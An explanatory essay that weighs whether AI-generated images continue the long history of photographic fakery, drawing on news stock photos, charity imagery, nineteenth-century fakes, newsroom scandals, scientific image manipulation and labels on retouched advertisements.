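Several reports on the controversy implied that news organisations were being fooled by AI stock images. The blogger Nick Heer doubted this and spent a few nights in November 2023 checking. Pixel Envy's *So Far, A.I.-Generated Images of Current Events Seem Rare in News Stories* describes his method. He searched Adobe Stock for recent wars and disasters, kept only the images marked as AI, and sorted them by number of downloads. He then ran the popular ones that looked like photographs through Google's reverse image search and wrote to publications that had used them.

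Heer found few cases at legitimate news organisations and none at high-profile publishers. A small news site in the US state of Georgia, Now Habersham, had put an AI war picture on an opinion piece. Its publisher said they had overlooked the AI notice, and replaced the picture with a real photograph. AI pictures of extreme weather had appeared in the Sheffield Telegraph and on a page of Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science. Fake local news sites often used AI images. Some apparent uses of the famous explosion image were innocent, because the pages were citing an article that used it to show how realistic AI images could look.

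Heer acknowledges that his survey was light. He did it three years ago and checked only popular images that carried a label, so he would have missed the unlabelled ones. Mistakes certainly happened elsewhere. According to a commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney, the German regional site Nordhessen-Journal ran AI images of the war, apparently believing they were authentic stock photos.

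Spaggiari and colleagues studied the same controversy more systematically. They read 57 news articles about it, then traced six images that the coverage had called "widely shared" and found them in 97 places online. Most of these were articles criticising the use of such pictures. In the rest, the captions often referred to war and destruction in general instead of naming an event, and the publishers rarely disclosed that the image was AI-generated. Spaggiari and colleagues conclude that the pictures served more as illustrations than as documentary evidence, in keeping with the conventions of stock photography.

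Spaggiari and colleagues also analysed the colours of 762 of the most downloaded images on Adobe Stock, sorting photographs and AI images together into ten groups by their mix of red, green and blue. The AI images didn't form groups of their own, as they would have if they had a distinctive palette. They were more common in the darker groups, which the researchers interpret as a taste for dramatic, painterly effects. Colour statistics leave out faces, hands and lettering, so viewers may still be able to tell the two apart, but an editor can't rely on colour to identify AI images.

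Overall, the stock comparison predicted these results well. Most publishers who used the images used them like stock pictures. The six images are a biased sample because the scandal made them famous, but Heer started from download counts and reached a similar conclusion.

The comparison with stock photos can also count against AI images in the news, because some newsrooms objected to posed stock pictures long before AI. According to the guidelines that Pixel Envy quotes, the Associated Press avoids generic photos that readers could mistake for pictures of the story at hand, and The New York Times warns that posing a model as, for example, a laid-off executive "usually turns out to be a bad idea". By these standards, an undisclosed AI image of an explosion above a news story about Gaza is wrong for the same reason as an undisclosed photograph of an old explosion in another city, so comparing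 it to a stock photo doesn't excuse it.

AI generators widened the range of things a stock picture can show. Posed photography was limited to scenes that someone could afford to stage, which is why it had so many offices and beaches. Licensing fees would not have covered the cost of staging a bombed city, so publishers who wanted such a picture generally had to use one taken in a city that had been bombed. A contributor anywhere in the world can now use a generator to make a stock image of a particular war within weeks of its outbreak.

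Buyers have also lost some of the accuracy that photographs gave them automatically. In PetaPixel's account of the designers' complaints, a scientific illustrator says that decent-looking pictures often have the anatomy "totally off". A photographer might know nothing about herons, but the legs in the photograph would still bend in the right places. A stock photograph of a heron was therefore safe to use in a school textbook, even though nobody had intended it as evidence. This loss matters even to people who only want an illustration, and those who make the continuity claim have no good answer to it.

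In Bauernschmitt's survey, 23.6 percent of professional buyers said that they or their publication had at some point published an AI image by accident, up from 18.6 percent a year earlier. That share would tend to rise even if the rate of mistakes were steady, because the question asks whether an accident has ever happened. On the other hand, respondents can't report accidents they haven't noticed. The share with written guidelines on AI tools rose faster, from 38.6 to 55.7 percent.

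### Invented poverty

Charity campaigns are a harder case for the comparison, because a picture of a hungry child in an appeal both illustrates hunger and gives donors the impression of seeing someone their money might help.

Critics have long used the term "poverty porn" for pictures that exploit poor people's suffering to provoke pity. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) calls the AI version "poverty porn 2.0". Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected hundreds of AI images that aid agencies have used. He explains their appeal in PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*: "it's cheap and you don't need to bother with consent and everything".

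Alenichev means this as a criticism, but it also suggests a serious defence of using AI images. A starving child can't give meaningful consent to becoming the face of a campaign, and may come across the picture as an adult. A survivor of sexual violence could be in danger if somebody recognised her. A picture of an invented person avoids both problems, and a small charity that can't afford to send a photographer abroad can spend the money on its work. Heer came to a similar view about pictures commemorating September 11. He had wanted Adobe to ban realistic AI images of real events, then decided that a generated one could sometimes be kinder, since the people in a real photograph may not want to be permanently associated with a catastrophe.

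Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI*, a guide for charities, rejects the privacy defence, arguing that replacing people with stereotypes still misrepresents their communities. It says charities have honest alternatives, such as maps, diagrams, local photographers, or existing pictures for which the subjects have renewed their consent. Fairpicture has an interest here because it supplies photography to charities, but its point about alternatives is strong. A drawing is enough if the aim is only to protect somebody's identity. A realistic AI image adds only its resemblance to a photograph of a real person, which is also what may mislead the donor.

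Researchers at the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI images from 17 organisations, from large international charities to small local ones. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) reports that poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, followed by the environment with 35 and human rights with 32. More than one in ten of the images appeared with no acknowledgement that they were AI. The charge of presenting fiction as documentary therefore applies most directly to a minority, though some donors will surely overlook a small notice on the others. The researchers' warning that people may give money because of fabricated evidence is plausible, but counting images can't show how many donors were deceived or whether they would have given anyway.

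Disclosure can also distract from a charity's cause. The researchers sorted public comments on social media threads where AI charity images had appeared. They counted 141 comments about AI ethics and authenticity, 122 about technical and visual quality, and only 80, less than a fifth of the total, about the humanitarian issue itself. Civil Society gives no comparable figures for ordinary charity photographs, and comments on those presumably go off topic too. Still, a charity trying to draw attention to a famine would not want people to discuss how the picture was made instead.

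Photographers were posing poor people long before AI, and PetaPixel gives a staged photograph by Edwin Ong Wee Kee as an example. Kate Kardol, a communications consultant for charities quoted by Fairpicture, says the root cause is "enduring power dynamics and visual habits", not the technology. The commercial pressure is also familiar. A search for "poverty" on the stock site Freepik returned only AI images, and its chief executive, Joaquín Abela, blamed customer demand and said that resisting it would be like trying to dry the ocean.

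The staged photograph still had a real person in it, who could refuse, ask for payment, or tell a reporter years later that she had never been hungry and that the photographer had told her to look sad. With a generated image, the charity exploits nobody at a photo session, but there is also nobody who can later contradict its account. The United Nations took down a video containing AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after the Guardian asked about it. An actress in a conventional re-enactment could at least have described what the director told her to do.

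Donors also lose a little evidence about the charity when it uses AI images. A photographer who posed a villager in front of a dry well had at least been to the village, and a donor who doubted it could ask for the photographer's name. The photograph didn't prove that the money was well spent, and a charity could always borrow a picture from somewhere else. An honest label on an AI image keeps donors from drawing a false conclusion, but it doesn't show that anyone visited the village. A charity that uses only AI images therefore has to give donors some other reason to believe that it works where it says it does.

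## How common was photographic fakery before AI?

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), by the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, probably makes the best historical case for the continuity claim. He responds to writers who expect deepfakes, videos made or altered with AI, to destroy our ability to learn from recordings. Much of his evidence comes from Mia Fineman's *Faking It* (2012), which accompanied an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Fineman counts a photograph as manipulated if the final picture differs from what the camera "saw" and the change significantly alters the picture's meaning. She collected examples from the 1840s to the 1990s.

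Habgood-Coote argues that if deepfakes break the rules of honest picture-making so badly that nobody can learn from video any more, then earlier fakery should have made photographs useless too. People evidently went on learning from photographs, so it must be possible to learn from a medium despite a good deal of fakery. This argument works only if earlier fakery was common and of a kind that fools people.

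### Corpses, clouds and ghosts

Hippolyte Bayard staged the first known fake photograph by posing as a man who had drowned himself. He claimed to have invented photography, and he made the picture after Louis Daguerre beat him to a patent in 1839, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future of Deepfake Videos*. Bayard lived until 1887, so the picture can't have convinced anyone of his suicide for long.

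Landscape photographers faked skies because early negatives were so sensitive to blue light that an exposure long enough for the land left the sky blank. Many photographers took one negative of the land and another of the sky, and printed both on the same sheet. Gustave Le Gray reused the same clouds in different pictures. Eadweard Muybridge kept an archive of clouds and moons for his views of the American West, as the historian Andie Tucher (2017) describes in *I believe in faking*. Buyers may well have thought the clouds were real, but the mistake mattered little.

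In 1857 George Washington Wilson made a composite photograph by cutting out separate portraits, arranging them as a crowd and photographing the result. His gallerist received many enquiries about when and where all these people had met.

William Mumler, a Boston photographer, began making portraits in 1862 that seemed to show the ghosts of his sitters' relatives. Sceptics suspected double exposure, which adds a second, fainter figure to a picture, but those who followed him into the darkroom couldn't work out how he did it. New York charged him with fraud in 1869. The showman P. T. Barnum presented a fake ghost portrait of himself in court, but the judge released Mumler because the prosecution hadn't proved any trickery. Peter Manseau, who wrote a book about the trial, can't be sure how many people believed in the ghosts. He thinks many customers wanted comfort and didn't take the pictures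 literally.

Eugène Appert's pictures are much closer to modern propaganda. In 1871, after French troops had crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary city government, he issued a series of photographs of the Commune's crimes. Appert photographed the streets, posed actors in his studio and pasted them onto the street scenes. He then replaced the actors' heads with those of real communards, and painted in smoke and blood. He could take the heads from his own portraits, because he had photographed hundreds of the prisoners, according to the International Institute of Social History. Each picture carried a date, and the one showing a massacre of monks also gave the time, half past four.

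The government later banned the series for "disturbing the public peace", which the Metropolitan Museum of Art takes as a sign of its effectiveness. But a painting of a massacre can also stir people up, so the ban doesn't establish that buyers mistook the pictures for photographs of the events. In an essay for Cardiff University, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Habgood-Coote says that the pictures seem to have convinced a large portion of the French public, but in his paper he says that this is uncertain, though likely.

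Soviet retouchers worked for a government that also controlled the publishers. Jennifer Green-Lewis, reviewing Fineman's exhibition for caa.reviews, describes a photograph of Stalin with four other men at a party conference in 1926. In later books he appears with three of them, then two, then one. A reader without the earlier book had nothing to compare the picture with. The example is good evidence of what a state can do when it controls the archive, but weaker evidence about countries where a rival can publish the original.

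In the 1920s the New York Evening Graphic, a tabloid, illustrated events that no camera had recorded. Its staff photographed posed models, often scantily dressed, and pasted on the faces of people in the news. One of these "composographs" showed the film star Rudolph Valentino entering heaven, and gained the paper 100,000 readers, according to American Heritage's *What do you do if there's no photographer around when Valentino meets Caruso in Heaven?* (1982). Habgood-Coote says the Graphic presented composographs as genuine. But its editors invented the word and used it in captions, and its photo editor later insisted that they had never meant to deceive anyone. He had an interest in saying so, but readers can hardly have taken the picture of Valentino in heaven for a real photograph. Bob Stepno's *The Evening Graphic's Tabloid Reality* reviews criticism of the paper from the 1920s and concludes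 that nudity caused more outrage than manipulation.

These cases show that AI has not introduced new motives for faking photographs. Composographs anticipated pornographic deepfakes, and Appert swapped heads to discredit political enemies. In a similar case in January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing after her arrest at a demonstration. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of photographic deception* explains that it was an AI-altered still from a video in which she was calm.

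### What the computer added

By the early 1980s large publishers were buying machines that digitised photographs with a laser scanner so that an operator could edit them on a screen. *Digital Retouching* (Brand, Kelly and Kinney, 1985) describes the most important technique, cloning. The operator places two cursors on the picture, and the machine copies the colour and texture under one to the spot under the other. To remove a hiker from a mountain view, the operator can brush nearby sky and rock over him, keeping the original grain.

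They tried it for the cover of their magazine, the Whole Earth Review, which showed flying saucers over San Francisco. The saucers were pictures of one model, built from second-hand plates and toy kit parts. Brand slid one picture between a street light and the Transamerica Pyramid skyscraper, and the machine's operator blurred its edges and added a blue haze to make it look distant. Scanning and retouching took six hours on a machine that cost more than $1 million. Brand admitted that an airbrush or darkroom tricks could have done the same job, and said the computer just made it much easier.

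The best-known early case is National Geographic's cover of 1982, for which the magazine moved one of the pyramids at Giza to fit an upright page. The editor, Bill Garrett, wrote to a reader that the photographer could have achieved the same effect by standing a few feet away. He also asked whether the camels had been there naturally or someone had brought them for the picture. It is a fair question, but an editor who moves a pyramid at his desk no longer needs the photographer to have stood anywhere in particular. (Matthew Crippen, in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, says the staff cut and pasted by hand. The magazine's associate art director, Jan Adkins, attributed the change to its Scitex, one of the new machines.)

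In 1994 Time darkened O. J. Simpson's face in a police photograph on its cover. Weatherbed cites the edit as emphasising a racist narrative. Newsweek used the same photograph that week without the darkening, so anyone at a newsstand could compare them. Nine years earlier Time's chief of operations had told Kelly that the magazine did not doctor photographs and used its Scitex only for cropping and matching colours, such as making skin tones look right. Printers could darken a face long before computers, so the case is better evidence about editors than about software. Habgood-Coote notes that until the 1980s even undoctored photographs often lost dark faces in shadow, because manufacturers designed film and its processing around white skin.

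Computers had a bigger effect on whether tampering could be proved. Cloning left no visible trace, but at first an edited photograph could still be checked against its negative. J. D. Lasica (1989) reported in *Photographs that lie* that digital cameras would eliminate the negative too. "This is scaring everyone, because there's no original print," said the art director of a New Jersey newspaper.

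### The same warning for 150 years

Shortly after Mumler's trial in 1869, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The writer imagined a fake picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher with a young woman in his arms, and worried that such fakes would damage private reputations and confuse future historians. The 1985 article by Brand and colleagues, subtitled "The end of photography as evidence of anything", opens with a similar example. An imaginary lawyer argues that no court can accept a photograph of his client in a motel bedroom with a woman who is not his wife, because it could be a fake.

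In Lasica's article, the director of photography at the Sacramento Bee predicts that the photograph will survive "as a record of fact" for another three or four years. Around 2018, deepfakes prompted another round of warnings, including one about the collapse of reality. Weatherbed wrote in 2024 that we are "dangerously close" to having to be wary of every image we see.

| Year | Source of the warning | What a convincing fake took at the time |
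|---|---|---|
| 1869 | New York World | A darkroom and a skilled photographer |
| 1985 | Brand and colleagues | A machine costing over $1 million, an operator and six hours |
| 1989 | Lasica | A machine costing $300,000 to $2 million, with $8,000 computers catching up |
| 2018 | Writers on deepfakes | Free software, many pictures of the target and some expertise |
| 2024 | Weatherbed | A phone and a typed request |

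Past warnings that photographic evidence was about to end were wrong, which should make us doubt anyone who predicts a date for its end. But each warning concerned a technique that made fakery easier than the last. The fact that photographic evidence survived those techniques doesn't show that it will survive one that makes fakery easier still.

Habgood-Coote's reassurance relied partly on good deepfakes being difficult to make. In 2023 he pointed out that they still required large sets of images, considerable computing power and often a skilled impersonator. For still pictures, those obstacles have since largely disappeared.

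The alarmists of 1985 were also right about some things. Brand bet that within a year National Geographic would have to promise publicly to stop editing the content of its photographs. The promise doesn't seem to have come that soon, but by 1989 Adkins was saying that the magazine would never again move one of the wonders of the world.

### Why a list of fakes gives no rate

To compare the past with the present, we would need to know what share of the photographs people saw were deceptive. Fineman's exhibition can't tell us. It had roughly 212 works by 126 photographers, according to Collector Daily's *Faking It*, and she chose them because they were manipulated. A museum could put on an equally good show if one photograph in ten were fake or one in ten million. (Adobe sponsored the exhibition, and had an obvious interest in the message that Photoshop continued an old tradition.)

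The Rijksmuseum (2025) announced an exhibition of more than 50 early photo collages and montages, including a postcard of a gigantic ear of corn. Curator Hans Rooseboom said that many showed scenes nobody would have mistaken for reality, but that the boundary between real and fake was often hard to see even then.

Counts of known fakes can also be too low, because they include only those that somebody exposed, and others may still be in archives. In 1933 a London publisher accepted a set of photographs of aerial combat in the First World War. Archivists at the Smithsonian did not discover until 1984 that the supposed photographer had staged them with model planes.

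Habgood-Coote does suggest that fakery was once the norm, in American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s. He says they may be the best historical model for the world people fear deepfakes will create. He cites an engraver who wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs to some degree, and a magazine editor who wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'".

Tucher's research, which he cites, makes this a poor model. Photographs were "nearly invisible" in the mass newspaper press of those decades because many editors and readers preferred engravings. "Faking" generally meant modest improvements, such as touching up a portrait or toning down a glaring sky. In 1902, a photographer told a professional meeting "I believe in faking" and defined it as improving the picture by any means available. Readers of the 1890s were not surrounded by convincing photographs of events that had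 never happened, so the fact that they coped doesn't show that we would cope with such pictures.

After the battle of Gettysburg in 1863, Alexander Gardner and Timothy O'Sullivan moved corpses into more picturesque positions, and captioned the same bodies as Northern soldiers in one photograph and Southern soldiers in another. A 1905 trade journal described a newspaper paying a young woman ten dollars to pose as a suicide victim by hanging by the neck for a few seconds. But news photographers publicised the most outrageous cases to show that they were honest, so we can learn little from them about how often such fakery happened.

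Weatherbed claims, by contrast, that manipulations were "rare and unexpected for most of photography's history". She gives no figures, and the claim is too broad as stated. Fineman told Smithsonian magazine that almost anyone who visited a nineteenth-century portrait studio would have been offered a touch-up, perhaps a smaller nose. *Digital Image Tamper Detection Techniques* (Mishra and Adhikary, 2013) cites a 1989 Wall Street Journal article as reporting that 10 percent of colour photographs published in the United States were digitally altered or retouched. That figure is second-hand and includes both minor retouching and invention, but it is one of the few rates available.

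Systematic checks can find high rates of manipulation. The editor of the Journal of Cell Biology estimated that about 20 percent of the manuscripts it accepted had at least one figure that the authors had to remake because of inappropriate manipulation. In 2015, the World Press Photo contest for photojournalists disqualified 20 percent of its finalists, mostly for excessive processing. Both rates come from the digital era, and breaking a strict rule about processing is very different from inventing an event. Still, they are a reason not to assume that alterations were rare because few came to light.

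Weatherbed's claim is stronger if she means convincing fabrications that nobody disclosed. Habgood-Coote concedes that manipulation became less common after the 1930s, by which time news photographers had made a point of rejecting it. Kelly recalls in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything* that realistic alteration in the 1980s was so expensive that it was "a big deal", and mostly happened quietly for fashion pictures and magazine covers. Kelly had raised the alarm himself, so he had no reason to play the problem down.

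The two sides disagree less than they seem to, though the evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of how common fakery was. Photographs were often altered, especially portraits, but realistic pictures of invented events were probably rare in twentieth-century news. People's long experience with flattering portraits is therefore weak evidence that they can cope with large numbers of realistic pictures of invented events.

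### A return to doubt?

Crippen accepts that people have generally treated photographs as transparent, meaning that they assume a photograph shows something that really existed in front of a camera. Convincing fakes will wear this habit away. But he offers the reassurance that this is "a decidedly old turn", because before photography people had to judge every picture and report by asking where it came from. Readers of old newspapers knew that an etching might not show a real event. Kelly made the same point in 1985, writing that a century of reliable photography "was an anomaly".

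Crippen expects fakes to do less harm as trust declines, since a forgery fools only people who expect the real thing. He compares this to Kant's point that lying would stop working if everyone did it. When Crippen was at school, his classmates produced a newspaper suggesting that he was involved with prostitution. It hurt him a little but did little damage, because nobody believed it. He thinks a fake sex video could become more like that newspaper, though he doubts it would ever be harmless, because pictures affect people more immediately than words do.

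Habgood-Coote says that trust in recordings can survive a lot of fakery, while Crippen says that much of that trust will disappear and that we can manage without it. Someone who cites both to show that there is nothing to worry about needs to decide which prediction to accept.

Crippen's examples also suggest that the older normality was worse than he implies. He mentions the false account of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, which American leaders used to justify escalating the Vietnam War, and later claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Everyone knew that politicians could lie in words, and many people believed them anyway. People can be sceptical of a medium in general without knowing which particular claims to reject.

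Distrust of pictures also does harm when the picture is genuine. Crippen thinks courts might stop admitting security footage, but the police could still use it to identify a suspect and then look for other evidence, such as DNA. That may work for a burglary, but a person whose only evidence of a beating is a video on her phone would be worse off than when people trusted what they saw.

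## Did society cope with Photoshop, and by what means?

Whether society coped with Photoshop is easiest to check in news, science and advertising, because people in these fields wrote rules about edited pictures, and researchers and contest judges later measured how well some of those rules worked. News organisations did fairly well. Scientific journals did worse than most readers would guess, and labels on retouched advertisements seem to have done little for the people they were meant to protect.

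### How "fake" became an insult

News photographers turned against faking long before Photoshop. Tucher traces the change to a quarrel over the word "fake", which American reporters picked up from the theatre and the underworld in the 1880s. They used it cheerfully for small inventions that made a story livelier. One trade journal suggested that readers would prefer a story about a professor's romance if the woman's age and looks were changed. An 1894 handbook allowed imagination in "non-essentials".

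By the late 1890s, reporters who wanted to be seen as professionals no longer boasted of such things. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational New York World hung signs in its newsrooms that read "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!" Commercial and art photographers then adopted "faking" as a proud name for retouching, because it showed that they were artists and not just machine operators. News photographers wanted to be known for showing what was really there, so they called their less scrupulous rivals fakers. An illustrator could draw a rhinoceros at home, but a photographer had to go and find one, and nobody would be impressed if he might have painted it in afterwards.

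The rule against faking left a lot out. Tucher says news photographers virtually ignored small improvements to snow or sky, which most people excused. The rule was also partly marketing, which gave newspapers a reason to follow it, since a paper that sold its pictures as true could suffer if a competitor caught it cheating. Habgood-Coote concludes that changes in social practice did as much as changes in technology to deal with manipulated photographs, which seems right for the news.

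Tucher notes that many amateurs treat "Photoshopping" as a game, and that catching other people's fakes has become a competitive game too. That may expose some fakes, but an anonymous faker loses very little by being caught.

### Basra and Beirut

On 31 March 2003 the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page photograph by Brian Walski of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians to take cover near Basra. The Hartford Courant also put it on the front page, and a Courant employee noticed that several civilians in the background appeared twice. According to the American Journalism Review, the Times' director of photography fired Walski after he admitted altering the image. The Los Angeles Times' *Editor's Note* explained that he had combined two photographs, taken moments apart, to improve the composition. The paper printed both originals next to the altered picture.

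Three years later, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Reuters distributed a photograph by the freelancer Adnan Hajj in which someone had used Photoshop's clone tool to add smoke over Beirut. Bloggers then found two cloned flares in a second picture, of an Israeli fighter dropping a flare. Hajj said he had been removing dust marks from the first picture and denied altering the second. According to EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007), Reuters removed all 920 of his pictures from its archive and sacked its Middle East picture editor. Senior staff checked every other photograph filed during the conflict and found no digital manipulation. In new guidelines, Reuters banned cloning except to remove sensor dust and told photographers to leave all but minor Photoshop work to the picture desks.

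The Associated Press was just as strict in 2014, when it learned that Narciso Contreras had removed an object from one of his pictures. According to the British Journal of Photography's *Reuters maintains dogged silence on allegations of ‘staged images’*, the agency promptly and publicly dismissed him and withdrew his archive.

These punishments worked because the news business was small and its photographers were known. A photographer thrown out by Reuters could not easily find another agency with the same customers, and Walski's editor knew whom to call. The originals also existed, so the Times could settle whether the third Basra photograph was genuine by comparing it with the other two. An anonymous account offers neither a known photographer nor originals to compare, and its owner can open another if a platform closes it.

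The punishments also have a weakness as evidence, because both Walski and Hajj did clumsy work. The picture editor of the Telegraph said of Hajj's smoke, "An amateur could have done better". We know about these two because they left repeated figures and puffs of smoke in plain view, and nobody knows how many photographers who took more care kept their jobs.

The World Press Photo contest gives better evidence, because its staff check pictures that nobody has complained about. It introduced a rule on manipulation in 2009 and in 2014 began asking everyone who reached the second-to-last round for original camera files, according to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*. That year it disqualified 8 percent of the final entries, according to the British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*. It disqualified 20 percent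 in 2015 and 16 percent of 174 finalists in 2016. Changes to the rules on processing make it hard to identify a trend in these numbers.

TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* reports that in 2016, seven entries, or 4 percent of the finalists, were disqualified for cloning and 22 for extreme processing. Several photographers said they had mistakenly sent a version meant for a gallery. Even so, about one in six finalists failed a comparison with their original files, though they were professionals who had every reason to expect one. This suggests that professional pride was not enough to keep entries within the rules without checks.

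The checks are now fairly elaborate. In the 2026 contest, World Press Photo's *Verification process* required either a raw file (the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor) or an unedited JPEG with at least three frames taken before it and three taken after. Two independent analysts compared these files with the entry. Fact-checkers also examined the winners' captions, because an original file can't show whether a photographer staged the scene, for example by telling someone to kneel in the rubble. EPUK made the same point about Reuters in 2007, when critics accused photographers in Lebanon of staging scenes.

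An entrant with a generated picture would have to forge a camera file or a whole sequence of frames, which is possible but takes much more work than typing a prompt. A newspaper can also ask a stranger who offers it a picture for the camera file or the sequence of frames, and reject the picture if nothing arrives. Old newsroom methods can therefore still protect a careful newspaper's readers from anonymous fakes, but they don't protect people who see the same pictures on social media.

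### Copied bands

In biology, the photograph is often the result itself. A western blot, for example, is a test that shows proteins as dark bands, and a darker band generally means more protein. A researcher who copies a band from one column to another has therefore made up a measurement.

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, inspected by eye the images in 20,621 papers that contained the words "western blot", published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8 percent. Of these, 230 used the same picture for two different experiments, which is easy to do by accident. Another 356 contained a copy that had been shifted, rotated or reversed, and the other 196 contained an altered image, for instance one with duplicated bands or groups of cells. Bik and colleagues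 could not establish anybody's intentions, but they judged that at least half of the 782 papers looked like deliberate manipulation.

The rate was below 2 percent until 2002, reached 3.6 percent in 2003, and then stayed close to or above 4 percent. Photoshop is an obvious possible cause, as is the growing habit of researchers preparing their own figures. Previously, this work had often involved a professional photographer, who might notice a mistake. Older figures also had lower resolution, which could have hidden earlier tampering, so the rise can't all be attributed to software.

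The differences between journals are more encouraging. The Journal of Cell Biology had the lowest rate, 0.3 percent, while the International Journal of Oncology had 12.4 percent. The former was one of the first journals to inspect every manuscript for manipulation before publishing it. Its editor estimated that a fifth of accepted manuscripts had a figure that needed remaking, so screening seems to have kept many bad figures out of print, though authors kept submitting them. Part of the difference may be that authors with doctored figures chose less careful journals, a risk that Bik and colleagues mention.

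Software now does some of this work. Imagetwin, which the American Society for Microbiology began using in 2023, looks for matching images within a manuscript and in a database of published ones. If it finds a match, a specialist overlays the two pictures in Photoshop and subtracts one from the other, which leaves solid black if they are identical. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, report that the society screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts in a year and had concerns about 410, of which 248 involved duplication. Most authors had made honest mistakes, such as leaving in a placeholder image, and corrected them. The society revoked six acceptances after authors failed to provide original data or a satisfactory explanation.

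Chaturvedi and colleagues found duplications in 3.9 percent of accepted manuscripts and conclude that the problem has not grown since the 2016 survey. But they divided the 248 manuscripts with duplications by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those the program never screened. Among the screened manuscripts, the rate was 9.4 percent. This rate is fairer to compare with the 2016 survey's 3.8 percent, because Bik and colleagues also examined only papers likely to contain such images. The higher rate doesn't show that cheating has increased, since software finds copies that people miss, but it also doesn't support the conclusion that the problem has not grown.

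The record is much worse in some fields. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) were looking for promising treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. They became suspicious because hundreds of compounds had supposedly worked in animals, yet doctors still had no effective drug for patients. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that they checked all 608 animal studies they had collected and found problems in 243 (40 percent). By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 and retracted 19, but nine of the corrected articles still had problems or turned out to have new ones. The researchers checked this field because it already looked suspicious, so the rate is weak evidence about biology in general. But the findings do show that bad images can survive in journals for a long time, even when authors are named, their employers are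 known and editors can retract papers.

### When there is no copy to find

The main weakness of these methods is that they detect reuse by matching a copied band to its original, and a generated band has no original to match.

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 genuine images of western blots and mouse tumours from 16 published studies and asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make each one appear to show the opposite result. One instruction was to keep the background and reverse the protein trend. Each forgery took about five to ten attempts. They then showed the genuine and forged images to 24 researchers with PhDs and more than five years' experience.

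The researchers called 38.5 percent of the forgeries fake and the same share of the genuine images, so they did no better than guessing. The study left out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model produces a good forgery, but someone committing fraud would leave them out too. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article on materials science, reports a similar result from a survey of 250 scientists, who scored between 40 and 51 percent at telling real microscope images from generated ones.

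The best of the three commercial AI detectors in Luo and colleagues' test did better than the people. Given a random pair of images, one forged and one genuine, it would rate the forgery as more suspicious about 79 percent of the time, which isn't accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, found that one free detector caught 96 percent of generated blots but also flagged 46 percent of real ones. If a journal received 1,000 blots and 50 were generated, that detector would flag 48 of the fakes and about 435 genuine blots, so roughly nine in ten flagged blots would be genuine. Developers may be able to build better detectors for scientific images. *SciFigDetect* (2026) provides a test set of more than 220,000 real and synthetic scientific figures, because existing test sets concentrated on subjects such as portraits and landscapes.

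Journals largely rely on authors to be honest about using AI. *AI-Generated Figures in Academic Publishing* (2026) reviewed the policies of 12 major publishers and journals as of January 2026. Disclosure rules were common, but restrictions varied. Cell Press wanted AI figures clearly labelled and did not allow AI in data figures without review, whereas PLOS ONE did not explicitly ban AI figures that authors properly disclosed. Such rules help honest authors who want to know whether a generated diagram is acceptable, but dishonest authors will not disclose that they used AI.

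Luo and colleagues recommend that journals demand uncropped originals, such as a time-stamped photograph of the entire blot. World Press Photo does essentially the same, and the approach suits science well because scientists are supposed to keep their data and have employers who can investigate them. It works less well against paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, because the names on the papers belong to customers and a mill that can generate a blot can probably generate the uncropped version as well.

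### "Retouched photograph"

Advertisers rarely made a secret of retouching. *Altered Images* describes some alteration as standard in print and online, from whitening teeth to lengthening legs. People have known about this for years, so advertising is a good test of whether the public adapts once it understands a technique.

Several governments tried requiring labels on retouched advertising pictures. Israel passed a law in 2012 that requires these labels and bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*. France passed a labelling law in 2016 and Norway followed in 2021. The French law applies to commercial photographs edited to make a model's figure thinner or heavier. Norway's also covers influencers who are paid to advertise.

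The case for labels depends on the harm coming from a false belief. If a young woman thinks a retouched photo shows how the model really looks, telling her otherwise should make her feel better about her own body. Psychologists have tested this many times, usually by showing women fashion advertisements with or without a label and then asking how satisfied they are with their bodies.

McComb and Mills reviewed 15 experiments published before February 2019 and found that, overall, the labels did not reduce women's dissatisfaction with their bodies or improve their mood. Some labels increased dissatisfaction among women who were already unhappy with their bodies and had accepted thinness as an ideal. Labels that specified what had been altered had a similar effect on women who tended to compare their appearance with other people's, perhaps because the labels drew their attention to the altered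 parts.

Labels may mean little to people who don't understand retouching. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia tested this with 363 female students, some of whom read an article on subjects such as photo manipulation before seeing the advertisements. Marist Poll warned that the result might disappoint supporters of labels. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), another review, describes the findings in this area as divergent, so some labels may help some people, but there is little evidence here to justify a law requiring them.

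*Altered Images* offers the explanation that knowing a picture is altered does not stop people from wanting to look like it.

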